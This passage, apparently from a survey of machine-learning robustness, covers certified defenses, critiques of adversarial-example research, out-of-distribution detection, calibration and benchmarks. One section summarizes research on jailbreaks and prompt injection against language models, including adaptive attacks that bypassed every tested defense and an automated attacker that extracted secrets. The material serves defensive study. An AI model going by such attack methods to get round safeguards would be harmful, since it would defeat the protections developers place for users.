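Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise permits a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs.

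| Radius | Noise (σ) | Correct and certified (%) | Correct without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

The certificate covers every alteration within the radius, including those nobody has thought of. No number of failed attacks can establish that. But the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, and the answer may be wrong. The reported score is also an average over test images. At a radius of 0.5, about half the photographs have no correct certified answer, and the score does not show whether these are the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

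### How real attackers behave

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small perturbations has little to do with security. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, could knock the sign over or put a bag on it more easily than design special stickers. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that people can't notice, and found no convincing case. Pirates who stream boxing matches crop the picture heavily, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, and malware writers can change their code in any way that keeps it working.

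The size of a change to an image poorly predicts whether people will notice it. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but counts as a large change. To show how much a size limit leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken with changes within its limit. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background around each digit. They also fooled it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

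The paper also describes an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defense lowers accuracy on these inputs from 95% to 90%, the attacker needs about 10 attempts on average instead of 20. Ian Goodfellow, who disagreed with his co-authors on part of this argument, wrote that developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect one. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Few papers connect a robustness score this directly to the decision about which model to use.

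Defenders of the research reply that a simple problem should come first. Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Carlini and colleagues accept that the threat model is unrealistic, but point out that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, who can make small changes too. This argument justifies using the test to find weak models, but not trusting a model that passes. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best solutions to the toy problem did not carry over to other threat models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the same for adversarial training and adds that the method scales poorly to larger models.

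### Language models

Research on attacks against language models has largely dropped the restriction to small changes in the input. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce content its developer tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks found with general search methods, some automated and some guided by people, bypassed all 12 defenses, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The earlier papers had tested their defenses with fixed lists of attacks or weak searches, much like the tests of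 image defenses before 2018.

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that problems in adversarial machine learning have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four had helped to break the image defenses. The paper examines six areas of research, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and "unlearning", the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model.

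Adversarial attacks are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but there is no formal rule for deciding whether text is harmful. There is also no obvious limit to set on the attacker. Researchers needed a limit for images because the correct label depends on the input. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is correct. But a language model should never produce certain harmful text, whatever the input, so any input counts as a possible attack. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the language model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could just train it to give wrong labels.

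Strong attacks are harder to find in text because it consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradients much less useful. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore cannot generate the worst cases automatically and train on them, as Mądry and colleagues did, and most train against known attacks instead. Robustness is also hard to certify without a formal definition of failure or a limit on the attacker.

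A second language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Judges make mistakes, and many implementations count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the text is harmless, so the score contains almost no information about severity. If a defense filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can score nearly perfectly and still let through harmful outputs that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result.

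Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. This view is largely compatible with their account and addresses the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues, but it does not help anyone measure progress. Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer every altered input correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can appear in many forms, including answers to questions that look harmless individually.

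A more practical view is that developers can surround a model with filters and other safeguards until failures are rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. Some researchers say security is already improving because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that average vulnerability may have fallen, but think worst-case security has barely improved.

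How much a safeguard helps depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose a new safeguard lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 50% to 1%. For a user who runs into one attack by accident, this cuts the risk fiftyfold. But an attacker who can make 500 independent attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that also detects repeated attempts and blocks the account could help in both cases, which is a reason to evaluate whole systems as well as models. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, which is good support for the claim that researchers cannot reliably measure progress against determined attackers, but does not show that there has been no progress.

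Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work address narrower, formally defined problems. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar recommendation and adds that academics should work on open models that others can test.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses meant to keep a model from revealing secrets it had received in advance. A language model played the attacker and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender's answers, a kind of adaptation that Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defense that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the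 user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can detect leaks because it can search each response for a known secret, but nobody has an equally exact test for dangerous advice.

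## Experiments: detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring uncertainty

A model can encounter inputs outside its area of competence even when no one is attacking it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If someone shows it an airplane, it has to answer "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence. A system that detected that the airplane was unfamiliar could abstain or refer the case to a person. Dietterich's outer loop, which detects novelty and then gathers new data, depends on this ability.

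Researchers call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They distinguish new kinds of object, such as the airplane, from familiar objects in a new form, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. None of the available labels is right for the airplane, but a good classifier should still label the blurred dog correctly.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each label k and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

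p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest probability a classifier assigned to any class as a score and treated a low score as a warning. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But it was usually more confident about real digits, so the score still helped distinguish them from noise. The AUROC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a lower score than a random familiar one, was 90%, where guessing gives 50%. The method did worse on subtler changes. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for recognizing words from blogs was only 61%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the baseline hard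 to beat.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 0 and 0, although the network responded more strongly to the first input. The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

It is about −12 for the first input and −10 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

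Other detectors look at the network's features, the list of numbers e(x) that its last hidden layer computes before the logits. The Mahalanobis method finds the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and scores a new input by

min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

its squared distance from the nearest class average. The covariance matrix Σ makes a given distance count for more in directions where the training features vary little. A nearest-neighbor detector instead measures the distance to the closest training examples.

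Measuring distance helps detect an unfamiliar object only if the network has learned features that distinguish it from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

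### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Developers can also train the model to be unsure about inputs from outside its task. This method, outlier exposure, adds a term to the ordinary loss:

average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers,

where the "right answer" for an outlier is an equal probability for every label, and α sets how much the outliers matter.

The result depends on which outliers the developer picks. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which adds a "none of the above" class, on a model that distinguished keyboards from porcupines. They used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The model then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. In another of their experiments, training a model to doubt a wide range of images through outlier exposure reduced its accuracy on altered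 images of familiar objects, such as a blurred dog, by more than 10%.

### Density models that prefer foreign images

Density models can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Such a model learns how probable each input is, p(x), without using labels, and the system refuses to answer when p(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density.

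A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, and two other types of density model behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers assigned a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to the lower variance of pixel values in house-number images, which places these images closer to the center of the distribution that the model learned from CIFAR-10.

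An input can have high density under a model and still be atypical. If 3,072 numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging groups of inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This also fails in some cases. For a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had densities at least as close to the typical value as new faces did.

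A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious and has an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, rates larger numbers as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 92%. The best detector compares an input's density under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, but the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar one.

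### How the detectors compare

Researchers long tested their detectors on different datasets, and some tuned them on the test images. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared about 40 methods under the same rules, with separate images for tuning. They called unfamiliar images "near" if they were hard to distinguish from familiar ones and "far" if they were easier to distinguish. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for some of the methods.

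| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbors | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (simplifies the features before scoring) | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |

No method was best on every dataset. Of these methods, ASH had the best scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure did well when its training outliers resembled the test images, but several methods that used no outliers beat it on the far images for CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The best result for near images on ImageNet was 82.2%, from ASH combined with training on altered copies of each photograph.

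The AUROC of most methods on near images fell by more than 10% when Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar objects, which a detector should accept. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors were reacting to changes in style as well as to new objects. Features from DINOv2, a model trained on a very large set of unlabeled images, did better than an ordinary classifier of the same size in every comparison, so progress in general-purpose models also improves detection.

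### The base-rate problem

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose 100 inputs in a million are anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs. It catches 95 anomalies and raises 49,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 527 is genuine. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 835 hours to check them all.

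That detector is far better than any in the table. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%. If the developer raised the threshold until half the alarms were genuine, the detector would catch only about 21 of the 100 anomalies. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 82% would have to flag about 63% of normal inputs to catch 95% of anomalies.

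Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized the problem and also reported AUPR, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of anomalies caught). In one test on news stories, where unfamiliar topics made up 4.5% of the data, the AUROC was 92% but the AUPR was only 56%. Their tests on CIFAR-10 were much less demanding in this respect because unfamiliar images made up 51% to 76% of the data.

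A third common metric, FPR@95, fixes one error rate and reports the other. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Their FPR@95 figures are therefore not comparable. None of these metrics accounts for how much harm a missed input would do.

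### Calibration and ensembles

A system that acts on a model's confidence needs that confidence to be accurate. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into buckets B_s by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s|/N) · |accuracy(B_s) − confidence(B_s)|,

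where N is the number of predictions. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and right on 70% of them, its ECE is 20 percentage points.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's probabilities with little compute. The developer divides all the logits by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out data. A deep ensemble takes more compute because the developer trains several networks from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities lowers confidence where the networks disagree.

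Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such methods still work when the data change. They altered images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. As the changes became stronger, every method's accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse. For the worst quarter of the altered versions of CIFAR-10, the ECE was at least 28.8 points for an ordinary network, 18.0 with temperature scaling and 11.0 with an ensemble of ten networks. On ImageNet the figures were 16.4, 12.9 and 5.3. Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect.

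Good calibration on ordinary test data did not carry over to changed data. In a test of predicting ad clicks, calibration on changed data was worse with temperature scaling than without it. Ensembles were the best method overall, but they also had serious limits. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

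Li and colleagues add that ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about which model fits the data. That uncertainty shrinks with more training data, even for objects the data do not include. In their experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

Calibration error is another average. A model can reduce it to zero by predicting the overall frequency of each label for every input, but those predictions can't identify a dangerous case. The logarithmic score and the Brier score, which uses squared errors, treat rare events differently. If an event happens after a model gave it a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the logarithmic penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the Brier penalty rises by only about 2%. Choosing the Brier score therefore removes most of the incentive to get small probabilities right.

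### Whether detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input, even as the data grow. Suppose some inputs could equally well be familiar or unfamiliar. The system should accept them if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flag them if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which policy is right.

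The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. If the possible inputs are unlimited and the model's capacity is limited, there can always be foreign inputs that the model has no basis for rejecting. Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions. When there are only finitely many familiar distributions, learnability requires that, for each one, a single classifier can come close to the best performance on familiar data and on every permitted kind of foreign data at once. Familiar and foreign images that differ clearly in both content and style can meet such conditions. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

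Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed differ from problem to problem, and several of the negative results become positive. This may reassure a developer with a particular system, but it doesn't provide one sample size that is enough for every kind of unfamiliar input.

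Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. Confidence measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the model's internal representation of an input is. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data. ImageNet photographs that contain several labeled objects are familiar but still produce low confidence, and confidence scores separated them from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 image models, detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

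To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, which no real detector would have. With the largest model they tested, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might extract more from the same features. Their argument is a convincing reason not to rely on a detector for guarantees, but a weaker reason not to use one at all, because an imperfect substitute can still catch many inputs, as the scores above 90% for far images show. Their preferred alternative, estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, also requires an assumption about that distribution.

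### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model from 2019, after training it on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, detection based on confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as MultiNLI, so a model could often label its pairs correctly, and failing to detect them need not have caused any harm. The same method accepted more than 92% of pairs from QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. That is a different task, and the model's labels don't fit it.

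Results from a small 2019 classifier are weak evidence about current language models, which are trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to them. These models can also be confidently wrong about familiar subjects. Research on their uncertainty now focuses mostly on whether an answer is correct. It has the same weakness that *Position* criticizes in AUROC, since many easy cases can hide one confident and serious error.

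Being unlike the training data is only a rough sign of danger. An image from a new hospital scanner may be unfamiliar but easy to diagnose, while an ordinary-looking scan may show a disease that the model often misses. Unlike most methods for rare failures, detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't require anyone to list the dangerous inputs in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these detectors could help to detect black swans. But researchers chose every unfamiliar image in the benchmark beforehand, and many show plants, animals or textures, so a high score is little evidence that a detector would catch events nobody imagined.

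A system that detects unfamiliar inputs also needs a safe way to respond to them. A hospital can send a strange scan to a radiologist, but a car that brakes for every unfamiliar shape may cause a crash. In the Uber accident in Tempe, the shifting classifications were a sign of uncertainty, but they delayed the braking instead of triggering it.

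## Benchmarks: how tests of distribution shift became leaderboards

Detecting an unfamiliar input helps if the system can decline to answer, but a self-driving car in fog still has to recognize pedestrians. Researchers therefore also measure how accurate models remain when the data change. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test for images. Its main score is an average, although Dietterich criticizes machine learning for focusing on average accuracy.

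### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich altered ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in low light, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the test. Developers are supposed to train on ordinary images and use the 15 types only for testing, because the aim is to measure how models handle unfamiliar images. Developers can use four extra corruptions, including raindrops or mud on the lens, to choose settings.

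Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where E_{s,c} is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, with individual results from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for a frosted-glass blur.

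The headline score therefore averages over severities and then over corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average-case performance, in contrast to the worst-case aim of adversarial research. Using the average instead of the worst case can change which model ranks higher. A version of the network VGG-19 had an mCE of 81.6, better than the 84.7 of ResNet-18, but its worst result on any one corruption was 94, compared with 91 for ResNet-18. Every type also has the same weight, however common or dangerous it is, although the maker of a self-driving car would presumably care more about fog than about image compression.

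A second score, the relative mCE, measures how much the corruptions raise a model's error rate, again compared with AlexNet. ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 had a better mCE mainly because it made fewer mistakes on uncorrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

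### WILDS and the worst group

Artificial fog may not resemble the changes that occur when models are used in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, and chose the metrics with specialists in each application. The table shows how models with ordinary training performed on five of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | Score (%) | Comparison | Under shift |
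|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumors in tissue from a new hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam: identify animals seen by new cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CivilComments: recognize toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: classify land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon: predict star ratings by new reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |

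For CivilComments and Amazon, the comparison is the same model's average accuracy. For the other three, it is the score without the shift.

Three of the ten datasets report a worst group or region, and Amazon reports the 10th percentile across reviewers. Most of the others use some form of average, though iWildCam's gives rare and common species equal weight because ecologists most need accurate counts of endangered animals. A leaderboard can therefore give weight to the tail, but the Amazon score, like a chance constraint, does not measure how badly the model performs for reviewers below the 10th percentile.

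A drop in accuracy may come from harder data rather than from the shift itself. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes individual heads harder to pick out. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a wheat detector on a mixture that included images from the test regions. It reached 63.3% on those regions, compared with 49.6% for one trained without such images, so unfamiliarity probably caused most of the difference.

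Koh and colleagues chose the ten WILDS datasets for their large drops in performance and left out others where the shift did little harm, including a test of object recognition for driving in different locations. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can do serious damage, but not of how often they do.

The benchmark was also hard for methods designed to withstand shifts. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%. It scored lower than ordinary training on each of the other nine datasets, though in some cases by less than the variation between runs. Two methods that encourage a model to rely on features that work in every training domain did little better overall.

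### RobustBench and its standard attack

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defenses worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard that tests every image classifier with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. An earlier benchmark had averaged over attacks, which is a poor measure of security because an attacker needs only one that works.

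The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defense: models with no usable gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. Athalye and colleagues had found that such defenses often stop the standard attacks without making the model more robust. But the rule also excludes randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues accepted this because they valued a reliable ranking over one open to every defense. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, flag results that may be unreliable, and report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

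RobustBench's adversarial score takes the worst change to each image, then averages over images, as adversarial training does. RobustBench also ranks models on the corruptions from ImageNet-C, where the score averages over both corruptions and images.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the standard attack is unrealistically strong. At the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, simple algorithms detect nearly all the altered images, so the attack would rarely succeed against a system that included such a detector. The attack also becomes less effective as image resolution increases. These findings are a good reason not to treat a model's rank as an estimate of risk for a whole system. They are a weaker defense of the models themselves, because Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested once they knew how each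 one worked.

### What rising scores meant

Researchers had worried that years of competition on the same test sets had produced models that did well only on those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, so progress on the leaderboards had been real.

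*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that robustness to artificial corruptions seldom carried over to natural distribution shifts. Koh and colleagues cite this result as a reason for building WILDS.

The same divide appears in research on predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. With such a prediction, a developer could decide not to use the model on that data, or to have a person check its answers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten prediction methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on, but generally failed on natural shifts.

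Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line once the axes were suitably rescaled, so a model's ordinary test score predicted how it would rank after the shift. The pattern was weaker on some datasets, including Camelyon17. These results partly justify the field's work on average accuracy, because that work was also improving accuracy under shift. However, both accuracies are averages, so two models at the same point could fail on different cases, and one could make far more dangerous mistakes.

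In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that ordinary training matched or outperformed specialized methods on standard datasets when they tuned all the methods with equal care. Five years later, Yu and colleagues wrote that no algorithm had yet shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many of these benchmarks do not contain the problem they are supposed to test. A classifier that tells cows from camels by the color of the ground will still do well on new photographs if most of the cows in them stand on grass. A proper test would put the cows on sand. Models that relied more heavily on ground color would then do better on familiar data and worse on shifted data, so the two scores would not rise together.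 On this view, the success of ordinary training reflects the datasets more than the specialized methods. The results for group DRO are consistent with this argument, since its clearest gains came on datasets such as Waterbirds and CivilComments, where a misleading pattern does harm the worst group.

### Robustness that comes with capability

If robustness scores rise whenever models improve in general, a company can present any better model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. Hendrycks is one of the authors. For language models, the method has three steps:

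1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of those scores along which the models differ most (the first principal component), and use it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

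For image models, accuracy on ImageNet served as the capability score. The results for robustness varied widely.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that models find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI: sentence pairs selected to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and other changes to text | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
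| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Gradient attacks on ImageNet photographs | −41.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with capability. ImageNet-A and ANLI may once have measured something distinct, but more capable models now tend to score higher on them. Resistance to jailbreaks and gradient attacks did not improve with capability in the same way. The paper also notes that early research on corruptions proposed scores that controlled for general ability, such as relative mCE, and that later work moved away from them.

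When the correlation is close to 100%, a company would nearly always pick the same model by robustness score as by accuracy. The robustness score could still lead the company to use none of the models, if even the best one fails too often.

One reason to be careful with the method is that users benefit when a failure disappears, even if it disappears only because models became more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on the problems that larger models will not solve, and they warn that gains in capability also make models more useful for building weapons. Another reason, which they acknowledge, is that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero.

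The estimates are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of −31.4% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −63% to 10%. That interval assumes the models are independent, but many belong to the same families. All 63 image models behind the robustness results had undergone adversarial training, so the figures may not apply to models trained without it. Because the method compares only rankings, it does not show how many failures remain. Two benchmarks could both have a correlation of 98% even if the top score were 99% on one and 40% on the other.

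### When the test turns up in the training data

A model can also raise its score by learning the particular corruptions in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined training methods that alter images to make models more robust. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the study found that some of these methods worked well only because the alterations resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

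Developers no longer have to do this deliberately. Many vision models now learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found examples that resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Modern models scored so similarly on ImageNet-C that it barely distinguished them, and a high score no longer showed whether a model could handle something new.

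Their replacement uses six distortions too odd to be common online. One rebuilds the photograph from small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The test has only 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", to allow a comparison with people. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

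A large model trained on LAION got 99.8% of the unaltered photographs right. Its accuracy averaged about 57% over the six distortions, including 88.2% with the bright and dark squares, 45.2% with the mosaic and 24.6% with the stickers. To confirm that the distorted images were still recognizable, the researchers trained the model further on images with the same distortions. Its average rose to about 88%, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs slipped to 99.2%. The experiment also shows how far a robustness score can rise when the model has seen the test distortions.

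Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best model far outperformed the best person when stickers, geometric shapes, or the bright and dark squares covered the object. The two were closer on the other three distortions, and people were ahead on the most intense version of the one that redraws the image as bent vertical lines. The comparison may favor the models somewhat, because it set the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people. The result is still a clear change from a few years earlier, when people did much better than models on distorted images.

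However, people and models made different mistakes. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. A model can therefore beat people on average and still fail on images that most people find easy.

### Right once or right every time

Humanity's First Exam, published by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026, tests models on easy questions. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and the benchmark distinguishes getting a family right at least once from getting it right consistently.

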